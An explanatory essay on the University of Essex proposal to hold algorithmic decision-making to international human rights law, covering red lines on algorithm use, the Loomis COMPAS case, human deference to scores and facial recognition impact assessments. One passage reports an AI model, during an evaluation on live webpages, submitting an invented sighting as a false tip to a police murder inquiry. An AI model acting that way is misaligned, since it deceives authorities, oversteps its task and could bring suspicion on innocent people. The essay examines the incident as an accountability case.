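# The Essex proposal to govern algorithmic decisions by international human rights law

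## What the Essex lawyers proposed and why

Governments and companies use algorithms to make or inform decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, which children a council treats as at risk, and how long an offender spends in prison. Algorithmic accountability means that those who build or use such algorithms have to explain, justify and answer for the results. In 2019, three lawyers at the University of Essex, in England, argued that international human rights law (IHRL) already provides a framework for this. IHRL consists of the treaties that bind states to respect and protect individuals' rights, and the bodies and courts that interpret those treaties.

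The argument grew out of the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project (HRBDT), which ran at Essex's Human Rights Centre from October 2015 to March 2022. According to the University of Essex's *Human Rights, Big Data and Technology* page, the Economic and Social Research Council, a British public funder, contributed £5 million and the university contributed £1 million. More than 30 Essex academics took part, in fields including computer science, economics, philosophy and sociology. Others joined from Cambridge, the Geneva Academy and Queen Mary University of London.

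Two publications set out the core of the argument. The project published *The Universal Declaration of Human Rights at 70*, by McGregor, Ng and colleagues, in December 2018 to mark the declaration's anniversary. *International Human Rights Law as a Framework for Algorithmic Accountability*, by McGregor, Murray and Ng, gave the fuller legal case in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly* in April 2019. Lorna McGregor was a professor of international human rights law and directed the project. Daragh Murray was a senior lecturer in law at Essex, and Vivian Ng was the project's senior research officer.

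### Who owes what under human rights law

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. The Declaration is not a treaty, but states later turned most of its contents into binding law, above all in two treaties of 1966. One covers civil and political rights, such as liberty, fair trial and privacy, and the other covers economic, social and cultural rights, such as health, work and social security. Further treaties deal with racial discrimination, women, children and people with disabilities. Expert committees monitor how states carry out the treaties and publish General Comments. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) explains that these comments clarify what a treaty requires without formally binding anyone. Regional bodies such as the European Court of Human Rights decide individual cases.

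States have several duties under these treaties, two of which matter most here. The duty to respect requires the state not to violate rights itself. The duty to protect requires it to take reasonable steps to stop others, including companies, from harming people's rights, and to investigate, punish and redress the harm when prevention fails.

A state's human rights duties over algorithmic scoring depend on who uses it. If a police force scores suspects for their risk of reoffending and the score leads to an arbitrary detention, the state has breached its duty to respect, because the police are part of the state. When a private bank's scoring of loan applicants shuts out an ethnic minority, the state may have breached its duty to protect if its laws and regulators left the bank free to do this.

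The bank's position is different because companies are not parties to the treaties. The 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which John Ruggie drafted as a UN special representative, do apply to companies directly. They set out an expectation that companies will respect rights, offer remedies and carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing, reducing and accounting for their effects on human rights. The article is accurate in calling this an "expectation", since a company that ignores the Guiding Principles breaks no international law, though it may break a national law that a state has passed to meet its duty to protect. When the article appeared, a UN working group had recently produced a first draft of a treaty on business and human rights. In 2026, Thais and colleagues still describe states as the primary bearers of formal legal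 obligations.

### What transparency leaves out

The article mainly criticizes reliance on transparency. By 2019 the literature on algorithmic accountability was sizeable, and most of its proposals were to disclose an algorithm's purpose, its input data, the weight each input carries, changes to the system, and how much of the decision a human made. Other proposals were technical. Some authors wanted to use blockchain, a shared ledger of transactions, to trace which data had fed into a decision, and others wanted to program in rules that prevent or detect unfair outcomes.

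McGregor and colleagues accept all of this as necessary. People can hardly challenge a score if they cannot find out how it works. They also list reasons why disclosure may not achieve much:

- A system that keeps learning may have changed since its makers described it.
- Companies guard their code as property.
- Publishing the rules for selecting tax audits would help people evade them.
- A full account of the software does not reveal how far the official who read the score deferred to it.
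- Explanation takes money and expertise, and many users bought the algorithm to save money.

But the case does not rest on these practical troubles. Suppose disclosure worked perfectly, and a woman who lost her benefits knew exactly how the system had scored her. She would still not know whether the score had wronged her, who had to answer for it, or what they owed her. The article sorts what is missing into five gaps:

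1. There is no agreed meaning of harm, so each organisation can choose its own. A company's "community values" might cover privacy and omit freedom of expression or discrimination.
2. Nobody looks at the whole algorithmic life cycle, the stages from conception and design through development to deployment and use. Decisions at one stage limit what is possible at the next. If the developers did not build in a way to monitor for discrimination, the eventual user may have no means of detecting it.
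3. The duties of states and companies are unclear, especially where one organisation builds a system and another uses it.
4. The idea of remedy is too narrow. People in the field tended to mean repairing the algorithm. An effective remedy in IHRL also includes redress for the people harmed and measures against repetition.
5. Attention comes after the event, when prevention is no longer possible.

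The life-cycle gap and the after-the-event gap are nearly the same complaint, since anyone who examines an algorithm at the conception stage is no longer waiting for it to do damage. The gap about harm is the fundamental one, because without a definition of harm there is nothing in particular to prevent, remedy or assign responsibility for.

### What the law is supposed to supply

McGregor and colleagues claim that IHRL makes three contributions. First, it defines harm as the violation of any internationally agreed human right. Second, it attaches duties to that harm and provides mechanisms for carrying them out, such as human rights impact assessments (studies of how a system affects the whole range of rights), independent oversight bodies, complaints procedures and courts. Third, it covers the whole algorithmic life cycle, from the first idea for a system to its daily use, because the duties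 apply to whoever is acting at each stage.

The proposal depends mainly on the link between the definition and the duties. If someone shows that a result violates the right to liberty, the state is legally required to stop the violation, compensate the victim and prevent a recurrence, whatever its own officials think of fairness. Calling the result "unfair" expresses disapproval but doesn't oblige anyone to act. The Essex lawyers complained that much of the debate in 2019 treated action against algorithmic harm as voluntary.

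The Essex lawyers say their framework is neither exclusive nor ready-made. They leave some problems to other fields, such as data protection law, and concede that the responsibilities of companies are still developing. On the University of Essex's *Algorithmic Accountability* page, the project responds to the charge that this approach obstructs innovation. It argues that the charge makes an exception of new technology, when human rights law applies to every other sector and a technology's benefits do not exempt it from that law.

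### The example of bias

The word "bias" shows what a legal definition can add. Engineers, journalists and lawyers all use it, often for different things.

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it errs systematically in one direction. A tool that overstates everyone's risk of reoffending by ten percentage points is biased in this sense, but it does not necessarily disadvantage any ethnic group relative to another. Discrimination is a legal category. As summarised in the 2018 report by McGregor and colleagues, the human rights treaties define it as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference that is based on a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and has the purpose or effect of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of the characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral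 but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

A tool can also be free of statistical bias and still discriminate in the legal sense. Suppose police patrol one minority district far more heavily than the rest of a city, so its residents are arrested more often for the same conduct. A tool that learns from those records might predict future *arrests* with no statistical bias. If a court then treats the prediction as a measure of dangerousness, the district's residents get longer sentences because they lived under heavier policing. There is a strong case that this is indirect discrimination, and checking how accurately the tool predicts arrests would not reveal it.

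The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty on civil and political rights, accepts a difference in treatment if the criteria are reasonable and objective and the aim is legitimate. So somebody has to judge, rather than calculate, whether the disadvantage is justified. The article says that well-developed tests exist for direct, indirect and intersectional discrimination, but it does not apply any of them to figures from a real tool.

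Even if an auditor found no discrimination in a sentencing tool, McGregor and colleagues would ask whether it respected other rights. The right to liberty includes protection against arbitrary detention, so the reasons for detaining a person must be specific to that person. A risk score, even one free of discrimination, is based on how people with similar records and backgrounds have tended to behave. Under the right to a fair trial, a defendant needs to be able to contest what the court relies on, which is hard if the vendor keeps the weights secret or nobody can explain how the model reached its result.

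Not every use of a risk score is unlawful. A judge who treats the score as one piece of evidence among several may stay within the law, but a sentence based on the score alone would cross one of the Essex lawyers' red lines, their term for uses that IHRL forbids. The example shows why they want the whole list of rights considered, since the tool would have passed an inquiry confined to discrimination.

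### Human rights and ethics principles

Criticism of the ethics principles that technology companies were publishing at the time is a side issue in the 2019 Essex article. The article objects to vague terms such as "unfairness" and to definitions of harm that come from voluntary corporate policies, but it calls the discussion of building ethical values into algorithms a welcome start.

The 2018 report notes the AI principles that large technology companies had issued and the national strategies that governments had published over the previous year. McGregor and colleagues write that some of these give the impression that regulation has to start from first principles, when the natural starting point is the law that already applies. They would keep the documents but build human rights into them systematically.

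The University of Essex made the argument most bluntly in *Operationalising Human Rights Standards in the Governance of State and Business Use*, a statement it submitted to Britain's 2021 assessment of research. The university accepted that strategies framed as ethics or "responsible" AI have value, but argued that they are an insufficient basis for regulation because they give users of AI too little guidance on how to meet their existing human rights obligations, including on safeguards, oversight and remedies.

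That statement was written to show that the research had influence, and some of its claims need care. According to the statement, the article and the 2018 report directly shaped two resolutions of the UN Human Rights Council. One of the resolutions dates from 2017, before either work had appeared, so any influence on it must have come from the project's earlier submissions and meetings. Firmer evidence comes from a 2020 report in which the UN Secretary-General cited the article for the view that human rights law is a key guiding framework for responding to technological change. The approach seems to have had less influence on people who build and buy AI. Chatham House, the London policy institute, has observed that advertisements for corporate AI ethics jobs usually do not mention human rights, and that governments working on AI ethics may bring in human rights lawyers late or not at all.

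The 2018 report also covers topics that the article mostly leaves out. It recommends a human rights-based approach, which UN agencies first created for development work. This approach is wider than the law and includes principles such as participation and inclusion. The report calls privacy and equality "gatekeepers" because losing them often leads to the loss of other rights. It also describes the good and bad effects of AI on education, work, health, old age, policing and refugees.

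The most distinctive feature of McGregor and colleagues' proposal is that it puts the right to benefit from science at the centre of AI policy. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration says that everyone has a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and the 1966 treaty on economic, social and cultural rights repeats the idea in binding form. In 2012 Farida Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur in the field of cultural rights, had broken this right down into parts such as accessibility, affordability, avoidance of harm and intellectual freedom. Including the right means that human rights law sets aims as well as limits, so a government that restricted every risky system but left the useful ones to the rich would still be failing. But the right has had little use, and the report itself quotes a UN description of it as "greatly neglected". Officials who want to know what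 it requires therefore have much less practice to consult than they would for privacy or fair trial.

### Whether the measure of harm is a shared one

The 2019 article concludes that IHRL defines harm "in a universally accepted form". This implies both that nearly all states accept the same list of rights and that people who apply the list to a particular algorithm will find the same harms. The first claim is much easier to defend than the second.

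In *Beyond a Human Rights-based approach to AI Governance*, Nathalie Smuha rejects the common objections that human rights are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow or too abstract to guide AI governance. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) sets out her replies.

Smuha answers the charge of Western bias by arguing that countries across the world agreed to the Universal Declaration through ordinary diplomacy, and that there are moral grounds for treating rights as universal even where governments infringe them. The diplomatic argument is weaker than it sounds, because the UN had only 58 members in 1948 and much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule. Later events are better evidence. Newly independent states ratified the treaties, and a world conference in Vienna affirmed the universality of human rights by consensus in 1993.

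Mei and Sag (2025) have since argued, in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, that the rights language in the European Union's AI rules is cover for managing risk and keeping institutions stable. They say this reflects Europe's history and that other democracies have no duty to copy it. The Essex argument can accommodate this criticism, because a state that rejects the EU's rules is still bound by the UN treaties it has ratified.

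Smuha answers the charge of individualism by arguing that free, healthy and educated people make for a better society, and that most rights already allow limits for the sake of others. This addresses the worry that rights ignore the public good, but it deals less well with harms to a group when no single member has a strong complaint. IHRL does have resources for addressing such harms. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) points to two rights with a collective side, but finds them largely absent from binding frameworks for AI.

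As the institute describes it, the charge of narrowness is that rights govern only the relation between a person and the state. Smuha answers that states increasingly enforce them against private companies too. Others have applied rights to a wider range of issues. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, applies the right to life to AI as a threat to human existence.

Smuha sees abstraction as partly a strength, because a broadly worded right can cover a technique that nobody foresaw, and courts and legislators turn principles into firmer rules over time. The drawback is that interpretation varies from case to case. She partly concedes this objection, and her paper ends by calling for concrete legal rules and better enforcement. She warns that without them, a human rights framework for AI may fail in its purpose.

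The philosopher Cansu Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, raises a problem that is not among Smuha's four, which is that rights can conflict. An AI system that diagnoses disease serves the right to life, but building it requires patient records, which puts privacy at risk. Canca argues that if developers cannot fully protect both rights, the Universal Declaration offers no guidance and only ethical reasoning can help. The list of rights does not resolve such conflicts, but human rights law provides more guidance than Canca suggests. The Declaration permits limits on rights to secure the rights of others, and courts have developed tests for deciding when an interference is necessary. Still, a judge applying these tests is weighing one good against another, which is close to what Canca means by ethics.

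In *Critically Embracing Human Rights Frameworks in AI*, Catriona Gray cites the Essex article in explaining why IHRL appeals, but disputes the hope, which she finds in Smuha, that human rights can provide moral certainty and settle political arguments. Following the political theorist Joe Hoover, Gray holds that people will always contest what human rights are, and that they also use rights to contest authority. A movement might invoke rights to deny that a state may use biometric surveillance at all, a question that a compliance exercise would not address if it took the state's authority for granted. Gray also asks who counts as an expert, because professionals who alone decide what counts as a harm may favour immediate, calculable effects over diffuse or new ones.

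Gray wants human rights used more widely, but with less confidence that they settle disputes. Her argument seriously weakens the phrase "universally accepted form", but it is less effective against the more limited claim that IHRL gives opponents a common vocabulary and a place to take their dispute. A court can decide a case even if the underlying disagreement continues. Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, takes roughly this middle position, arguing that human rights law can supply authoritative definitions of disputed words such as "fairness" but that people should approach it with "tempered expectations".

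A more recent objection is that a fixed list of rights might miss some of AI's problems. *Do human rights frameworks identify AI's problems?* (2025), in the *International Journal of Human Rights*, reviews how scholars have used rights to diagnose these problems. Some focus on privacy, some select the rights that fit the case, and some take a holistic view. The Essex proposal is holistic, since it insists on the full set of rights. The paper finds the selective approach closest to theories of how people identify problems in practice, and warns that formal, closed and rigid frameworks may hide new problems. This is the strongest recent version of the objection because it questions the first step on which the Essex argument depends, naming the harm. But it comes from a literature review. To establish the objection, a critic would need to identify a serious harm from AI that no recognised right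 covers, even on a generous reading.

Thais and colleagues provide a little direct evidence on whether experts agree. They asked practising human rights experts to rate questions for a test of how well language models reason about human rights law. The scenarios concerned the right to water, and one was set in a fictional settlement with dry standpipes and overpriced boreholes. The experts gave a passing mark (4 or 5 out of 5) in 91% of ratings for questions about which legal rule applied, 73% for questions about which kind of failure or breach a scenario showed, and 63% for questions about applying the rules. Some reviewers noted that a single scenario could plausibly show several kinds of failure or breach.

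This is weak evidence. The pilot covered one right, most scenarios had two or three raters, and raters answered the application questions by ranking rules by authority and relevance, a format the team itself considers a poor test of application. The lower figure may reflect bad questions more than disagreement among experts. It is also roughly what one would expect if lawyers agree on a list of rights but still have to argue, case by case, about what the list requires.

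## Deciding whether an algorithm may be used, and how much it may decide

McGregor and colleagues first ask whether international human rights law allows an algorithm in the decision at all, whereas most writing on algorithmic accountability in 2019 assumed that an organisation may use one and asked how to make that use acceptable. They want the organisation to settle this first question at conception, before design begins, and to revisit it during design, testing and deployment, when new effects may emerge. The law may prohibit the use permanently, or only until the organisation fixes a defect.

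Public bodies can easily miss this first decision because it looks like an equipment purchase. McGregor argued this in *Accountability for Governance Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a reply to the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti, who feared that new technology would make the existing ways of holding international organisations to account redundant. If a parole board announced that its members would stop using their own judgment, it would have to defend the change in public, but much the same change can pass as a technical upgrade when software brings it about.

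McGregor calls the decision to adopt such software a governance choice, meaning a choice about how a public body does its job. Inspecting the software would not reveal some of the consequences of that choice. Police officers who follow instructions on a tablet may lose touch with the people on their beat, and an organisation that buys technology while its budget is shrinking may cut something else to pay for it. Automating paperwork may benefit patients by giving nurses more time with them, although a hospital may later decide that it needs fewer nurses. McGregor wants public bodies to explain these choices, consult the people affected and accept review. In 2018, people tended to get a chance to object after a public body had committed to the technology, when the only questions left were about how it worked.

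### Algorithms that get round the law

The first red line forbids an organisation to use an algorithm if the purpose or effect is to get round human rights law. A government crosses it deliberately if it uses software to discriminate against a minority. An organisation also crosses it if its system causes indirect discrimination, even if it meant no harm.

When the problem is an unintended effect, the ban is usually temporary. For example, some lenders have added social media activity and shopping habits to the repayment records traditionally used in credit scoring. McGregor and colleagues warn that such data may be linked to race or gender. A lender that finds such discrimination has to stop using the score until the discrimination is gone, and still owes a remedy to the people it wrongly refused. For a private lender, this is only an expectation unless national law makes it binding. Because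 a postcode can carry much of the same information, deleting the suspect inputs may not be enough, and the lender has to check the results.

The article's example is a study from Stanford University. The researchers took photographs from a dating site and inferred each person's sexual orientation from the gender of the partners that person sought. They then tested whether a deep neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, could tell orientation from the face. They concluded that the network did so more accurately than people, and said they did the work to alert the public to the risk. Critics replied that such a tool could expose people to abuse and endanger their lives.

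McGregor and colleagues argue that an algorithm may not make a decision that a person would be barred from making. For example, IHRL treats people's own account of their sexual orientation as fundamental to their dignity and freedom, so officials generally may not decide it for them, with or without software.

This example fits a permanent ban much better than a temporary one, though the article goes on to discuss modifying an algorithm to remove its discriminatory effects. Modification would not help here, because the objection is to drawing the inference at all, and a more accurate version would expose more people. The red line concerns the use of an algorithm in decisions, and the researchers made none. A police force in a country that punishes homosexuality would clearly cross it by running the tool on photographs of suspects.

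The legal basis is weaker than the example makes it seem. The article cites the Yogyakarta Principles for the rule on self-identification. A group of human rights experts adopted these principles in 2007, and they are not a treaty. The rule also needs exceptions, since asylum officials have to assess whether someone who claims to have fled persecution for being gay is telling the truth. A court could probably still rule against the police force in the example under the treaty rights to privacy and non-discrimination.

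### Decisions an algorithm may not make alone

The second red line concerns how much an algorithm decides. McGregor and colleagues hold that it may not be the sole basis for certain decisions, sentencing among them. Their full argument runs as follows:

1. IHRL prohibits arbitrary interference with rights. To avoid being arbitrary, an interference must rest on reasons specific and relevant to the person concerned. The UN Human Rights Committee applies this both to detaining people and to keeping them detained.
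2. Algorithms that learn from large datasets describe how groups behave. Such a tool might estimate that 60 of every 100 people with a certain record will reoffend, but it cannot show which 60. A bigger dataset improves the estimate for the group and leaves this problem where it was.
3. These algorithms also work from correlation. Whatever predicts reoffending need not cause it, and the prediction leaves out a person's ability to choose differently.
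4. A decision that rests on the algorithm's output alone therefore lacks reasons specific to the person. It is arbitrary, and IHRL forbids it.

Under the Essex proposal, the rule against sentencing on a score alone therefore also covers bail and parole. Even when the score is only one piece of evidence, the decision must pass the three-part test that applies to any interference with rights.

The argument covers only programs that make predictions. A program that calculates a prisoner's release date from the length of the sentence and the days already served uses a fixed rule and facts about that prisoner, so the second and third steps don't apply to it. McGregor and colleagues state their conclusion for any decision that directly affects an individual's rights, but they work it out only for decisions about liberty. They mention hiring and medical treatment as areas where the same question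 arises.

### Whether judges do anything different

A judge who refuses bail to a young man with six arrests and no job expects trouble because of what other young men with similar records have done. If inferring from a group makes a decision arbitrary, the judge's decision is arbitrary too. Relying on correlation doesn't distinguish the algorithm from the judge either, since judges seldom know what causes a particular person to offend. As they stand, the second and third steps of the argument would condemn almost any prediction that one person makes about another.

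The argument works only if it rests on something a judge can do and a risk score can't. A score takes a fixed list of inputs. Suppose the young man committed all six offences with an older brother, and the brother has since died. A judge can hear this and decide that it matters, but the formula has no input for it. The judge also gives reasons that the man can dispute and a higher court can review. On this reading, "reasons specific to the individual" can include generalisations, as long as someone has considered whether they hold for this individual.

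McGregor comes closer to this version in the reply to Benvenisti, who had argued that algorithms distort the duty to exercise discretion with an open mind. An analysis of a whole population may miss the circumstances that make one person's case unusual, and noticing them is one of the main purposes of discretion.

The repaired argument depends on the factual claim that judges notice exceptions and mostly notice the right ones. Judges can also use their discretion badly, for example by being lenient with defendants who resemble their own sons.

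It also ties the red line to tools with fixed inputs, which were the usual kind in 2019. A language model can read the whole file, including a letter about the dead brother, and write reasons that mention it. To rule out such a system, the Essex proposal would need a different argument, perhaps that the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the result, or that the state owes a prisoner a human who answers for the decision. Neither argument is about groups, so neither follows from the original four steps.

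### The COMPAS score in State v Loomis

The article's main test case is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The Supreme Court of Wisconsin applied the American constitutional right to due process rather than IHRL, but it faced the same question of how much a score may count in deciding a sentence.

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS is a commercial tool that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff place, manage and treat offenders. It uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and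 violent reoffending.

Loomis scored as high risk on all three. The background report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years in confinement and five under supervision.

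Loomis could read the scores and 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including that he had 12 previous arrests. He could not find out how COMPAS weighed the answers or turned them into a score, because Northpointe treated this as a trade secret. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Because of the secrecy, the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. The court nevertheless held that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate.

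The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and argue that other facts made the scores wrong. For future cases, it ruled that a judge may consider a COMPAS score when deciding, for example, whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison or what conditions to attach to probation. The score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score.

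Any background report that includes a score must now carry written warnings. They tell the judge that:

- the weighting is secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

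One of the court's reasons for these limits doesn't depend on the argument about groups. Sentences serve to punish, deter and rehabilitate as well as to protect the public, and a forecast of reoffending has no bearing on how much punishment a past act deserves. For sentencing, this is a firmer basis for the second red line than the one McGregor and colleagues use. It applies less to bail and parole, where much of the decision rests on the forecast.

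McGregor and colleagues accept that the ruling looks compatible with their red line, since the score may inform a sentence but not determine it, but they object to the safeguards. The court presented risk tools as part of a move towards "evidence-based" sentencing and contrasted them with a judge's intuition. They argue that this makes the scores look more objective than other judgments and so encourages judges to defer to them. The warnings may lead a judge to give a score less weight, but they include no guidance on how much less. Their main objection is that neither the defendant nor any other body can examine how the answers become a score. The court considered the inputs and the outputs, but violations of rights can also arise in the process between them.

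That last criticism is the strongest, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson, a member of the court, supports it. She agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers. They had also refused, over her dissent, a brief in which Northpointe offered to discuss the tool. A page of warnings will hardly equip a trial judge to weigh COMPAS scores if the state's highest court could not find out how the tool worked.

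The authors' claim that the algorithm had a "significant bearing" on Loomis's liberty is weaker. The trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. Loomis's own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if it had not referred to COMPAS.

But nobody can verify what the judge would have done without the score, so a judge can satisfy the court's rule by listing other good reasons even if the score changed the outcome. The permitted and forbidden uses also overlap, because a judge who finds that an offender cannot live safely under supervision has usually decided to send that offender to prison.

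### When the human in the loop stops deciding

The ruling leaves a human in the loop, meaning that a person makes or reviews a decision informed by an algorithm. Social media companies do the same when software flags posts that may promote terrorism and moderators decide whether to remove them. A moderator can recognise that a post is offensive but lawful and leave it up, which protects the author's freedom of expression.

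The safeguard fails if the person just adopts the algorithm's answer. According to McGregor and colleagues, the person may do this because they don't understand how the algorithm works or assume that it is neutral and accurate. Disagreeing with it also takes more explaining than agreeing. The algorithm can then become the sole decision-maker in practice, and the decision crosses the second red line even though an official has signed it.

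McGregor expects deference to grow with the stakes. If a parole board releases a man with a serious conviction and a high risk score, and he reoffends, the board will have to explain why it went against the score. If it keeps him in prison, nobody will ever know whether he would have reoffended. Officials are therefore most likely to defer in decisions about liberty, where independent judgment matters most. Training them to understand the tool would not remove this incentive. Their employer would also have to support them when a well-reasoned release turned out badly.

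A human "on the loop", who reviews decisions after the algorithm has made them, may have even less influence. If the review covers only clear cases of unfairness or discrimination, the reviewer never considers the facts afresh and has little discretion.

Neither the article nor McGregor's reply measures how often people defer. The *Loomis* opinion offers a rough benchmark, reporting that Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool does not register. What staff actually did may have differed, but any organisation could check how often its officials override the score. If they accept it in all of a thousand cases, they have probably stopped deciding. A 10% override rate would be more reassuring but wouldn't prove much, because officials might be overriding the wrong scores. To check this, the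 organisation would have to compare the outcomes of overridden cases with the tool's predictions, and there is no outcome to compare for people who stayed in prison.

### Answering for a system nobody can predict

McGregor and colleagues argue that a government or company keeps the same obligations when it deploys an algorithm whose effects it cannot foresee, because it knows this and chooses to go ahead. They suggest that the choice "might actually result in heightened responsibility". They reject, as a starting point, the argument made by some writers that people bear less responsibility for an algorithm's actions when they could not have predicted them.

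"Heightened" could mean that the organisation has to take more precautions, as someone who stores explosives does, or that it deserves more blame when harm follows. The article supports the first reading better. It calls for organisations to make clear the parameters within which a system decides, even if they cannot predict each result, and to build in safeguards that work when the system does something unexpected. It offers little authority for the second reading. Its nearest precedent is aviation, where a pilot or company may still be liable for errors involving an autopilot, but that example shows existing responsibility continuing rather than increasing.

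A recent incident shows how the claim might apply to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, although McGregor and colleagues did not consider such a case. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quoted the tip, in which Claude claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The police later found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

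Anthropic chose to let a model act on live pages that nobody had vetted, and some online forms go to the police. On the Essex argument, it is therefore a poor excuse that the company could hardly have predicted this particular tip. The parameters were also loose. ABC News reported that Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

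The case also shows the argument's limits. Anthropic is a company, so human rights law only sets expectations for it. The tip also does not appear to have violated anyone's rights, which is consistent with Anthropic's assessment in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. If the tip had reached detectives, they might have questioned an innocent person because of an invented sighting. But there was no victim to compensate, so the framework's only remaining demand is prevention.

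Anthropic says it is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely, and it has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The suspension is closer to what the Essex lawyers ask for, because it limits the damage even when the model does something its training failed to prevent.

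## Assessing the effects on rights, with London's facial recognition trials as the example

Once an organisation has decided that the law lets an algorithm play some part in a decision, the Essex framework requires a human rights impact assessment to find out how the algorithm would affect people. Human rights law does not explicitly require one, but Murray, in *Using Human Rights Law to Inform States' Decisions to Deploy AI* (2020), derives the requirement from the duty to respect rights, since a state that must not violate rights has to work out beforehand whether its plans would do so.

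In 2019, impact assessments of algorithms mostly dealt with privacy and discrimination. McGregor and colleagues proposed that assessors apply the full legal meaning of both, including indirect discrimination, and then consider every other right, including procedural rights such as the right to a fair trial.

Live facial recognition can affect rights that privacy and bias checks miss. The software compares faces on a live camera feed with a list of wanted people, called a watchlist, and alerts an operator to possible matches. A system that deletes unmatched faces at once might pass a privacy check, and one that makes errors equally often for every ethnic group might pass a bias check. Neither check would measure whether police cameras keep people away from a demonstration, which would affect their freedom of assembly.

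McGregor and colleagues want an assessment at each stage of the algorithmic life cycle. During design and development, the assessor tests whether the algorithm works as intended and questions the assumptions behind it, while the developers can still change or abandon it. Once the algorithm is in use, the assessor monitors its actual effects. If a facial recognition system was not designed to record each alert and how officers responded, the police cannot work out how often they stopped the wrong person.

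### The three-part test

Finding that a system interferes with a right does not settle whether the system is lawful, because most rights allow some interference. Under the three-part test, the interference must:

1. be in accordance with the law, which means that it has a basis in domestic law and that the rules are public and clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use their power;
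2. pursue a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime;
3. be necessary in a democratic society, which means that it answers a "pressing social need", is proportionate to the aim, and rests on relevant and sufficient reasons.

Police surveillance rarely fails on the aim, so disputes are usually about clarity or necessity.

Courts mostly apply the test after someone complains. Murray's essay turns the European Court of Human Rights' case law on necessity into a procedure that a government can follow, and record in writing, before it deploys anything:

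1. **State a specific objective.** "Preventing crime and protecting public order" describes nearly all policing and gives no idea of what officers will do. Finding people with outstanding arrest warrants as they pass through one part of a city is specific enough.
2. **Show why the objective is needed.** Preventing murder is a far more pressing need than detecting petty theft. In the warrant example, the police might have to say whether these people are hard to reach by other means, and for which offences.
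3. **Specify the circumstances of use.** This includes how long the cameras will run, what evidence puts a person on the watchlist, who can see the data, and whether other software will analyse it.
4. **Compare alternatives.** Officers can already visit a wanted person's usual haunts or interview relatives. The police need to know how well this works, and how likely a wanted person is to walk past the camera.
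5. **Ask whether the tool continues an existing capability or is a step-change.** A border officer already compares a traveller's face with a passport, so software that does the same arguably continues an existing capability. Facial recognition across a whole city's cameras could reveal people's movements and associates, which the police could not do without it even with far more staff.

The answer to the fifth question affects which reasons can help justify a tool. Murray argues that a government may cite savings when a tool continues an existing capability, because it can spend the money on protecting other rights. Savings should not help justify a step-change, because there is nothing similar to compare the cost with. If the objective changes later, the analysis has to start again, which helps prevent a tool justified for serious crimes from being used for trivial ones.

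The procedure establishes only how useful a tool would be, so the government still has to assess the harm and weigh it against that usefulness. The fifth question is also harder to answer than Murray's examples suggest. A camera van parked outside a station for an afternoon resembles what police officers have always done, which is to watch crowds for faces they know from photographs, but no officer can memorise thousands of faces and check every passer-by against them. The vans fall somewhere between the passport desk and the citywide network, and the essay gives no rule for such cases.

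### What happened in the London trials

London's Metropolitan Police carried out ten test deployments of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. When the software signalled a match, officers in a control room compared the two images and decided whether to send colleagues to stop the person.

For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed the last six deployments, starting at the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford in June 2018. They sat in the control rooms, spoke to officers on the street, attended briefings and read the force's legal documents. Their count of what happened to the matches was:

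| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Matches by the software | 46 |
| Matches eligible for analysis | 42 |
| Matches that officers rejected as not credible | 16 |
| Matches that led officers to attempt a stop | 26 |
| People whom officers lost in the crowd | 4 |
| People whose identity officers checked | 22 |
| Wrong person | 14 |
| Right person | 8 |

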